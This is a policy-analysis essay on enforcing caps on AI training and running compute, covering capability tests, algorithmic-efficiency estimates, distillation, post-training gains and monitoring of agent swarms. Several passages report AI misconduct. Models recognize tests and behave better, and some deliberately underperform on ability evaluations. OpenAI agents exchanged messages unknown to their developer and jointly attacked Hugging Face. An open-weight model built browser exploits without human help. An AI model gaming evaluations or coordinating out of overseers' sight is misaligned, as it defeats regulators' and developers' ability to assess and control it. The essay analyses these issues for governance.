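A company could also comply honestly and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan thinks this could make development more dangerous.

A model may distort its own test results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems typically recognize when they are being tested and deliberately behave better, and that capable models may also hold back on tests of ability. The British draft lets inspectors hide their tests from the developer, but that doesn't help if the model recognizes the test. METR has been working on monitors to catch deliberate underperformance. It has also been considering highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether they are feasible. For now, a high score is decent evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score, which is what would clear a model, is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

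### Warning before the line

Tests quickly become too easy to measure progress. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 had the best score in 2020, at 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Newer tests last for months instead of years. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest range to hold "for a lot longer".

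Once the best models pass almost every task in a test, it can't show how far their abilities exceed it. The Decoder reports that METR said Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. But its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

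Testing a finished model also comes late for a law that prohibits development, because a regulator would prefer to know before training what the model will be able to do. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways to predict benchmark scores from inputs such as computation and release date, some directly and others by first predicting a general measure of ability. It checks these methods against existing models, then uses release date alone to make separate forecasts for basic agents and for agents with optimized tools and prompts. Such forecasts are useful for planning because they estimate what the industry will probably have by a given date, but a regulator can't use them to decide whether to approve one company's training run.

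Trends also change. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March the record was about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. OpenAI's loss figures show an even sharper break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. The break may partly be an artefact, since OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text.

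No one knows which abilities come with which loss, either. Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's graph (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A regulator can therefore use loss to predict that a system will be more capable, but not whether it will translate better or be able to break into banks.

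### Bans by effect and by proxy

Advocates can reply that laws often work without an exact definition or measure of what they prohibit. British drivers commit an offence if drink makes them unfit to drive, which is a ban by effect, and a separate offence if they have more than a set amount of alcohol in their blood, which is a ban by proxy. Similarly, the British AI draft defines superintelligence by its effect, and MIRI's agreement uses computation as a proxy.

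For drink-driving, researchers established how the risk of a crash rises with the amount of alcohol, police can measure that amount at the roadside, and drivers can stay well below the limit. For AI, computation is easy to count, but its relation to danger is uncertain and changes as algorithms improve. The difficulty with banning by effect is that a court would have to decide from tests whether a system *could* defeat the army, whereas courts normally judge an effect after it has happened.

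Larsen and colleagues favour a loss limit despite its flaws, because companies could correct the standard as people find ways around it. This works for an industry agreement but is much less acceptable in a law that can send people to prison for breaking a rule nobody had clarified yet. Kaplan proposes sharing data with OpenAI and others and using several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would make gaming harder, though a statute would need a rule for when the measures disagree.

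These problems are not equally serious. Parliament could fix the British draft's gap on approvals with one more clause, and the companies could agree within weeks on a common text for measuring loss. The ban on superintelligence itself is harder to fix, because no system it clearly covers exists yet to try the tests on. The precursor skills are a better place to start, since models already have some of them and examiners can check their methods on those models.

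An experiment could settle most of this question. Before two or three companies train their next models, independent teams would publish predictions of how well each model will hack, manipulate people and do AI research. Two examiners would then separately test every model, along with some that the developers had secretly trained to underperform. If the predictions held for a couple of generations, and the examiners agreed with each other and identified the models trained to underperform, a legislature could set a limit on capability with a safety margin as wide as the largest error. If models kept going from always failing at a task to always succeeding within one generation, and nobody had predicted it, no test of ability would give enough warning, and a ban would have to rely on limiting what goes into a model.

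## Do training limits hold as algorithms improve?

Inspectors can count the computation that goes into a model, but a fixed limit on it loosens as algorithmic efficiency rises. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP will permit stronger models in 2029 than in 2026 even if nobody amends it. Researchers describe this with the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency is measured relative to a starting year, so effective compute is expressed in that year's FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect of better algorithms to owning a larger fleet of chips. A training cap limits physical compute but not algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute can still grow.

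Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Over three years that makes 6³ = 216, so for a cap of 10²⁷:

10²⁷ × 216 ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

10²⁷ ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first figure is the compute needed to train the best legal model with the original methods. The second is how low the cap would have to be to allow only the capabilities it allowed at the start, and it would rule out the example model with 70 billion parameters. At this rate, the thousandfold difference between Aguirre's cap and MIRI's amounts to less than four years of progress. Someone who thought a cap of 10²⁷ was right in early 2025 should therefore want one close to MIRI's by 2029. MIRI's cap has the same problem, since Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, "potentially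 much more", by the time an agreement takes effect.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The basic way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a past result and see how much computation it takes to reproduce it later. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applies this method to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less computation, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

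Language models are harder to compare because nobody retrains the old ones every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than 200 of them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

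The sixfold estimate comes from capability scores based on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score C depends on its training computation F like this:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since those share their methods and data. They had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year among the strongest models, which gives

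e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If training computation had stayed fixed, scores would still have risen by about 0.3 a year. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55, so a fixed cap would allow an improvement of roughly that size every two years.

Twelve models are a small sample for estimating k, and the result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, and their central estimate rises to 9 if they track the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. At 60, a 10²⁷ cap would have to fall below 5 × 10²¹ within three years. By MIRI's estimates, 16 H100s could do that much computation in under four days.

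These estimates also use data from before 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at four to ten times, but that measures of capability did not speed up to match. The current rate could be well above six, or the faster drop in loss may matter less than it appears.

### Gains that appear only at scale

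All of these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions, such as changes to the optimizer and the activation function, each saved less than half the computation. All the tested changes together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

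Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the earlier standard design for language models, grew with the size of the training run. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage was 352 times. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and data also mattered more in larger runs. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale) that they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the period, or 9% a year.

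This could make a cap more effective. The transformer's measured advantage kept growing as companies trained larger models, even when nobody invented anything new, and a cap would end that growth. Gundlach and colleagues add that inventions are hard to recognize if they look unimpressive in small runs, so limits on computation might also slow discovery. But a new design would still deliver its full benefit in runs at the cap, and a cap of 10²⁷ leaves a lot of room to scale up. The argument therefore supports MIRI's low limit more than Aguirre's or ControlAI's.

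*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because computation was growing so fast. Under a long-term limit, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

Some evidence suggests that small runs have been improving faster than 9% a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of yearly public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so they combine to about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which probably explains much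 of the difference. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain | Loosening of a fixed cap in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 20× |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 216× |
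| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new designs, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 9× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 7× |

None of these studies measures how fast efficiency would improve if training were capped at 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP, which is what a regulator most needs to know. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated from there. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether the rate depends on scale. A government could commission that test by having one team train models with recipes from several different years at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The largest of those runs would take a thousand H100s little more than a day.

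### The caps against the models of 2026

Anthropic's disclosure offers a partial test at full scale. By Kaplan's figure, most of the Claude models of 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so Anthropic made large gains without training runs bigger than those of early 2025. This is evidence against the hope that progress stops when runs stop growing. The test is only partial because Anthropic had no limit on the computation it could spend on experiments and on larger models that the smaller ones might learn from.

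The published limits would have applied differently to different models. In the forum discussion of backslashN's note on the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the model Anthropic has delayed until January will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had just cut some earlier ones by a factor of about four because of Anthropic's announcement.

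| Limit | A run just under 10²⁶ | Fable 5.0, if 3 × 10²⁶ | The delayed model, if 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft and Miotti's 2023 treaty (10²⁴) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Sanders and Casar's pause (10²⁵) | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| *A Narrow Path* (10²⁷) | Legal with a licence | Legal with a licence | Prohibited |
| *Keep the Future Human* (10²⁷) | Below the cap, but registered | Below the cap, but registered | Prohibited |

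Some Claude models took "considerably less" than 10²⁶, so a few may even have come in under the American bill's line.

The result looks different in effective compute. Aguirre published the 10²⁷ cap in March 2025. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it would have risen about 23 times by December 2026, and a run just under 10²⁶ FLOP that month would be equivalent to up to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at March 2025 efficiency. Some of the 2026 models would then have used more than twice the effective compute that the cap was meant to allow. If efficiency grows threefold a year, they would still be below the cap. Whether Anthropic has already passed the level Aguirre wanted to prohibit therefore depends on a growth rate that nobody knows to within a factor of two.

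Efficiency also differs between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers can need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. It also finds that growth in computation explains most of the progress at the frontier, which fits poorly with Anthropic's experience in 2026. If the 61-fold spread is even roughly right, a single cap could hold back one company years before it affected another. Regulators couldn't work out the difference from published research, because much of the advantage comes from methods that companies keep secret.

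Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some strong models, and that relying on it alone had meant the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

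David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By MIRI's estimates, a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months, so the threshold would indeed cover companies much smaller than Anthropic. But Sacks is comparing the threshold with models trained on roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's models used far less.

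### What counts as training compute

A company can also get a stronger model under a cap by using computation that the official count leaves out. An appendix to Keep the Future Human proposes preventing this by working backwards from a model's output. The "compute causal graph" of an output is the set of all digital computations whose results, if different, could have changed the output. Anyone leaving out an earlier computation needs a clear reason to think it had no influence. A model's training compute is the total for everything in its graph, including the preparation of its data. If an input came from another AI, the count continues into that AI's own history, unless a person has significantly changed the input.

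In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose the larger model took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one takes another 2 × 10²⁵. The usual count for the small model is 2 × 10²⁵, but Aguirre's rule adds the larger model's compute, for a total of 8.2 × 10²⁶. Without this rule, a company could train one very large model and then sell small imitations of it that appear to be far below every threshold. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, it could be below 10²⁶ by the usual count and well above it by Aguirre's.

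Distillation also distorts the efficiency estimates, because when a small model learns from a large one, its gains look like the result of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues drop distilled models from their data for this reason.

Synthetic data works the same way. If model A takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and writes training data for model B, which takes another 4 × 10²⁶, then B counts as 8 × 10²⁶. If B then writes training data for model C, which also takes 4 × 10²⁶, C counts as 1.2 × 10²⁷ and is illegal, although no single run came near the cap. Aguirre's count leaves a company less compute for each new model it builds on its own earlier ones, which would offset some of the gain from better algorithms.

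The definition is hard to apply to text from the open internet because chatbots write a growing share of it. Read strictly, the definition adds the training compute of every chatbot that wrote any of the text, which no developer could trace. Regulators could exempt text that provably existed before chatbots became common, but they would need a reliable way to date it. Alternatively, they could ignore AI-written text below some share of the data, which would require a reliable way to detect it.

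**Merged models** combine the weights of two or more existing models. The appendix gives no example, but its definition covers them. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would produce an illegal model. If both were refinements of the same base model, the base would count only once, because the graph includes each computation only once. Merging takes so little computation that a person could do it at home, where meters in data-centre chips would not record it.

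When weights are reused, Aguirre's rule adds any further training to the original total. Companies know how their own models were trained, but someone who downloads a foreign model may have only the publisher's word for it. Cryptographic records from secure chips could help only with models trained after such chips exist.

Aguirre excludes discarded trials from the count if a person chose which version to keep. If a program made the choice, all the trials would seem to count, since any of them could have changed the result. A company could avoid that by having an engineer approve each choice. Most experiments that researchers use to find better methods wouldn't count either, because people read the results and decide what to do next. This is a reasonable way to measure what went into one model, but the cap then doesn't limit the research that lets developers train more capable models under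 it.

### Keeping a cap from loosening

The simplest remedy is a cap that falls every year:

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ gᵗ

where g is the expected yearly gain in efficiency. This has a political advantage over the reviews that Miotti and Aguirre propose, in which someone has to win agreement to lower the limit. With a schedule, someone has to win agreement to stop it from falling.

But legislators would have to choose g in advance. If they chose 3 and the true figure was 6, the cap would still loosen 32-fold in five years. If they chose 6 and the true figure was 3, a cap of 10²⁷ would fall to about 10²³ when 4 × 10²⁴ would have been enough, and the law would prohibit a lot of harmless work. Progress may also be uneven. Gundlach and colleagues think it consists of long periods of small refinements and an occasional big invention. If so, a schedule would be too strict in most years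 and far too lax after the next invention as big as the transformer.

A cap on training computation that keeps falling eventually reaches hardware that nobody monitors, and *The Closing Window* considers such limits probably infeasible once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that this problem is already close for Plan A, which would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities take, and estimated that training a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would need about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods. By MIRI's estimates, that would take a thousand hidden H100s more than three years, but only about seven months if algorithms became six times more efficient over another year.

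A second option is to tie the cap to measured capability. Regulators would test each new model, compare its score with the computation used to train it, and lower the cap when the same amount of computation starts to produce more capable models. They would not have to guess g, but they would have to rely on capability tests, with their weaknesses, and on honest figures for training compute, which companies normally keep secret.

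In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed. That false alarm rate is acceptable if an alarm only prompts an investigation, but a cap that fell automatically at every alarm would soon lose the support of the companies and countries it bound. Regulators would also have to settle on a reference model, because the measured growth in efficiency depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of the same series of models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

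The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress. MIRI would do this by restricting research, while Larsen and Dean would limit the share of a company's computation that goes into capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Auditors would have to classify every large job on a company's chips, and someone would have to define which research counts toward the limit. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough against a company that wants to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

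Training limits work best on research that needs a lot of computation. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study would take one H100 about seven hours at 40% of its rated speed, and no auditor could find everyone who tests new datasets on that scale. If the big gains appear only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a cap and an audit of the main companies might hold for many years, and a ban on individual researchers would add little. If researchers can learn to get much more out of small runs, governments would need that ban and would have to enforce it against people with a single chip.

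## Limits on running and refining models

A developer who already has a legal model can make it more capable without breaking a cap on training. The developer can let the model reason for longer, give it better tools, or run many copies that work together, none of which changes the weights. The developer can also put the model through more reinforcement learning, though whether that counts as training depends on the plan.

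### How much a finished model can still improve

The best figures are for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models that practised on coding, office, visual and security tasks. At each step, a model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, AI graders compared the attempts, and the training process adjusted the weights to favour the better ones. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, rose by 14 points for $2.6 million. Only 42 billion of its trillion parameters are active for any one token, so its pretraining took about

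6 × (4.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is below the 10²⁵ at which both ControlAI and Aguirre would start to regulate.

These gains level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) draws on experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours, and finds that for a fixed model and fixed training data

gain = G ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation used, G is the largest gain the method can produce, M is the computation that yields half of G, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using a tenth of M yields 9% of G, and using ten times M yields 91%. A limit on post-training therefore prevents most of the gain if it is well below M, but very little of it if it is far above. Regulators would have to measure M again for every new model and method.

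Some gains need almost no computation. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, merged versions of a model saved during one reinforcement-learning run. The merged model performed slightly better than any saved version and took no more computation to run. The improvement averaged one problem on a 30-problem mathematics competition. No limit measured in FLOP would prevent such gains, though they are small so far and the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

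Better tools can improve a model about as much as reinforcement learning can. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, describes a test of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, on 100 software tasks. The model solved 13 more of them after changes to its tools, context and feedback, with no change to its weights.

The effect of longer reasoning is harder to isolate, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. OpenAI's o1, which used both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, scored far above GPT-4o despite having about the same pretraining loss. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) repeats an estimate that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The figure is rough and secondhand, but if the same relationship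 holds at smaller scales, a company limited to a tenth of the reinforcement learning could compensate with about three times more inference.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, larger Xiaomi model ($2.6 million) | DeepSWE | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, smaller Xiaomi model ($0.9 million) | DeepSWE | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| Merging saved versions, 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 50.83% | 54.17% |
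| Merging saved versions, 7 billion parameters | HumanEval+ (programming) | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Tools, context and feedback, GLM-5.1 | 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 52.5% | 65.5% |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, GPT-4o to o1 | Epoch Capabilities Index (Anthropic's version) | 127 | 142.5 |

The evidence is weakest for cooperating copies. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that many agents working in parallel would be dramatically more capable. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show that hundreds of copies can do serious damage together, but not that a group can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. If Naam is right, a limit on the number of copies matters mainly because it limits how much they can do in a given time.

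### What each plan would restrict

MIRI's draft prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training. That is close to what it took to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts its reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from:

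0.0375 × (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

This run would have slightly exceeded the limit, and a slightly better method would have kept it under. Xiaomi's larger run was probably far above the limit. By MIRI's estimates, 10²³ FLOP takes about 28,000 H100-hours, which would cost less than $100,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

More than half of Xiaomi's money paid for generating and grading attempts, which means running models rather than changing their weights. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, but doesn't specify whether generating and grading attempts counts as part of a training run. The negotiators should settle this, because a developer who could leave out that work could do more training under the limit.

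The draft sets no numerical limit on a model's reasoning time, tools or copies. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before any model is dangerous to run, which would make such limits unnecessary. They concede that an invention making much better use of inference or fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement, and they saw early signs of one in OpenAI's reasoning models.

Aguirre would limit running directly, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. One passage of Keep the Future Human also applies the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to all the computation behind any single output, including the computation used to run the model. The essay's table of safety tiers applies it only to training. The broader version would restrict long projects in which AI agents build on their own earlier work. If a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then ran at full legal speed, it would use up the rest in

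(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ 10²⁰ = 5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 58 days

The count stops at any input that a person has significantly changed, so a company could extend the project by having staff rewrite the agents' notes. Even so, this is the only numerical limit in the three plans that gets tighter the longer AI agents work without people. Aguirre should clarify whether he intends this effect.

*A Narrow Path* limits each data centre to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. This slows training, which needs fast connections between chips, but a company can easily run copies of one model in many data centres. The plan's other conditions would do more to limit how companies run and refine models. Xiaomi's AI graders would probably violate the ban on AI improving AI, because their judgements determine how the weights change. The comparison with remote workers could also reveal that a model had become too capable through better tools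 or longer reasoning, if the examiners tested it with those tools and gave it that much time to reason.

### Ten million copies under the cap

Suppose a model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which corresponds to 100 billion active parameters. Aguirre's running cap would allow

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second

5 × 10⁸ ÷ 50 = 10⁷ copies at 50 tokens per second

Aguirre puts human thought at seven tokens per second, so each of these ten million copies would work about seven times faster than a person. The same computation could instead run about 700,000 copies at 100 times human speed, the speed Aguirre pictures for superintelligence. The cap doesn't limit how capable each copy is.

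Aguirre may have thought the cap was much tighter. His estimate of the computation a GPT-4-class model needs implies that the cap would allow only 100 to 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed. That estimate is probably about a thousand times too high, which would make the cap about a thousand times looser than he intended.

Real hardware at the cap would run fewer than ten million copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run at once. They project the number of chips from shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve. With today's best models, the chips could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent works 168 hours a week and an employee about 40, so this is roughly 33 to 170 million agents. But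 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026, which is 20 times the cap. If hardware at the cap could run ten million copies, those chips would run 200 million, more than the high estimate for three years of world production. The simple calculation must therefore be many times too high for the best models, which may be larger and also need a lot of memory for long tasks.

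The cap would be very loose even if the calculation were a hundred times too generous. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At 10¹³ FLOP per second each, they would together have used 7 × 10¹⁵, less than a ten-thousandth of the cap. A limit of 1,000 such agents would correspond to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the rated speed of about ten H100s. Governments couldn't enforce that limit without regulating every small office with a server, and the limit would end most commercial AI services.

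The cap does restrict the largest companies. The largest known data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to *Epoch AI*, or seven times the cap. A company couldn't legally devote all of it to one swarm of AIs doing AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion, Aguirre's main worry. The cap therefore slows such an explosion at a company that already has AI able to do the research, but does little to keep a model from being dangerous to begin with.

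A running cap set in FLOP per second would also loosen as hardware improves. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing capacity grew only 2.6 times while capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. Each unit of rated computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Chips often wait for data, so their raw speed is a poor guide to how many agents they can run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that includes memory and communication between chips. A cap based on such an index would loosen less, though regulators would have to update it for new kinds of models and tasks.

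### What counts as one system?

Keep the Future Human applies the running cap to a "system" of connected neural networks and other software. Its appendix defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a chatbot with a million unrelated users, this counts only the small amount of computation behind each conversation. The appendix also offers an approximation, the total speed of the cluster that runs the model, which would count all the conversations together. A large commercial service could therefore be far below the cap under the definition but far above it under the approximation.

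The definition is better because it adds together agents that influence each other, but not unrelated customers' agents. To apply it, inspectors would have to know which agents influence each other. OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had exchanged messages for months before the attack. An inspector who relied on the company's records would have counted those agents separately.

Slow connections wouldn't keep agents apart either, because text takes up so little space. If a token is about four characters, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second produces 200 bytes per second. For ten million copies, that comes to

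10⁷ × 200 bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits per second

or 16 gigabits per second. MIRI's draft uses 25 gigabits per second as one test of whether separate machines form a cluster. It also covers machines networked to work together, so such a swarm wouldn't escape the law, but inspectors couldn't detect it from the speed of the cables. They would need records of what the agents sent each other, and a way to check that the records were complete. Aguirre's lists of permitted connections could help if they covered ordinary network traffic as well as the fast links between chips.

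### Ordinary service or research?

ControlAI's and MIRI's plans both depend on knowing what a running model is doing. Scher and colleagues write that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this difficulty mattered little, because it wasn't obvious that models could advance AI research much. Anthropic's and METR's figures for 2026 suggest that it matters now.

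Running models for customers and refining them also look more alike than they used to. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step tasks now dominate the commercial use of AI models. A customer's agent that spends hours fixing a program puts much the same load on the chips as an agent improving a training script, or one making practice attempts for reinforcement learning. The slow cables MIRI proposes would stop the weight updates but not the practice attempts, which made up 44% of the cost of Xiaomi's larger run. Much of a prohibited run could therefore take place in a data centre with these cables.

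MIRI's draft proposes rerunning a sample of a company's declared work. This can show that the company ran the model it declared, but someone still has to read the output to find out whether the work was AI research. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thoroughly. Scanning for AI research would be harder because so much of it is ordinary programming.

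Suppose a service handles ten million agent sessions a day, of which 1,000 involve prohibited research. A monitor that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 950 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Investigators could reduce the load by looking only at customers with many alarms, but a company doing research on its own model has no outside customer to report. For monitoring to work, researchers would have to build monitors with far fewer false alarms, measure how often they miss disguised research, and find a way for a rival country to check the results without reading private conversations. If the monitors never become good enough, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. Doing so would be safe, but members would lose the continued use of AI that the draft promises them.

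### Weights that anyone can refine

A running cap enforced in large data centres doesn't limit people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in overall capability, and in October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3, without human help, studied published security fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser that didn't yet have the fixes. The attacks cost about $1,000 each. The model failed against Chrome, but Bogaart and colleagues think better prompting might change that, and no training limit covers prompting.

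Refining such models is also getting easier. Xiaomi released a model with 9 billion parameters, along with training tasks and the software for reinforcement learning. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could spend up to 10²² FLOP on it without permission. Generating a token and learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter, so this would cover

10²² ÷ (8 × 9 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ tokens

or about a million attempts as long as those in Xiaomi's own runs. Sixteen H100s could do that in about a week under MIRI's favourable assumptions.

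MIRI's post-training limit is meant only to prevent large modifications of released weights. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. ControlAI would prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models. Aguirre's and ControlAI's policies could work for future models if governments adopt them in time, but wouldn't let governments recall a model that people have already copied. Sanders and Casar's ban on possessing a system with a precursor trait would apply to those copies, but police would have to find them on private computers.

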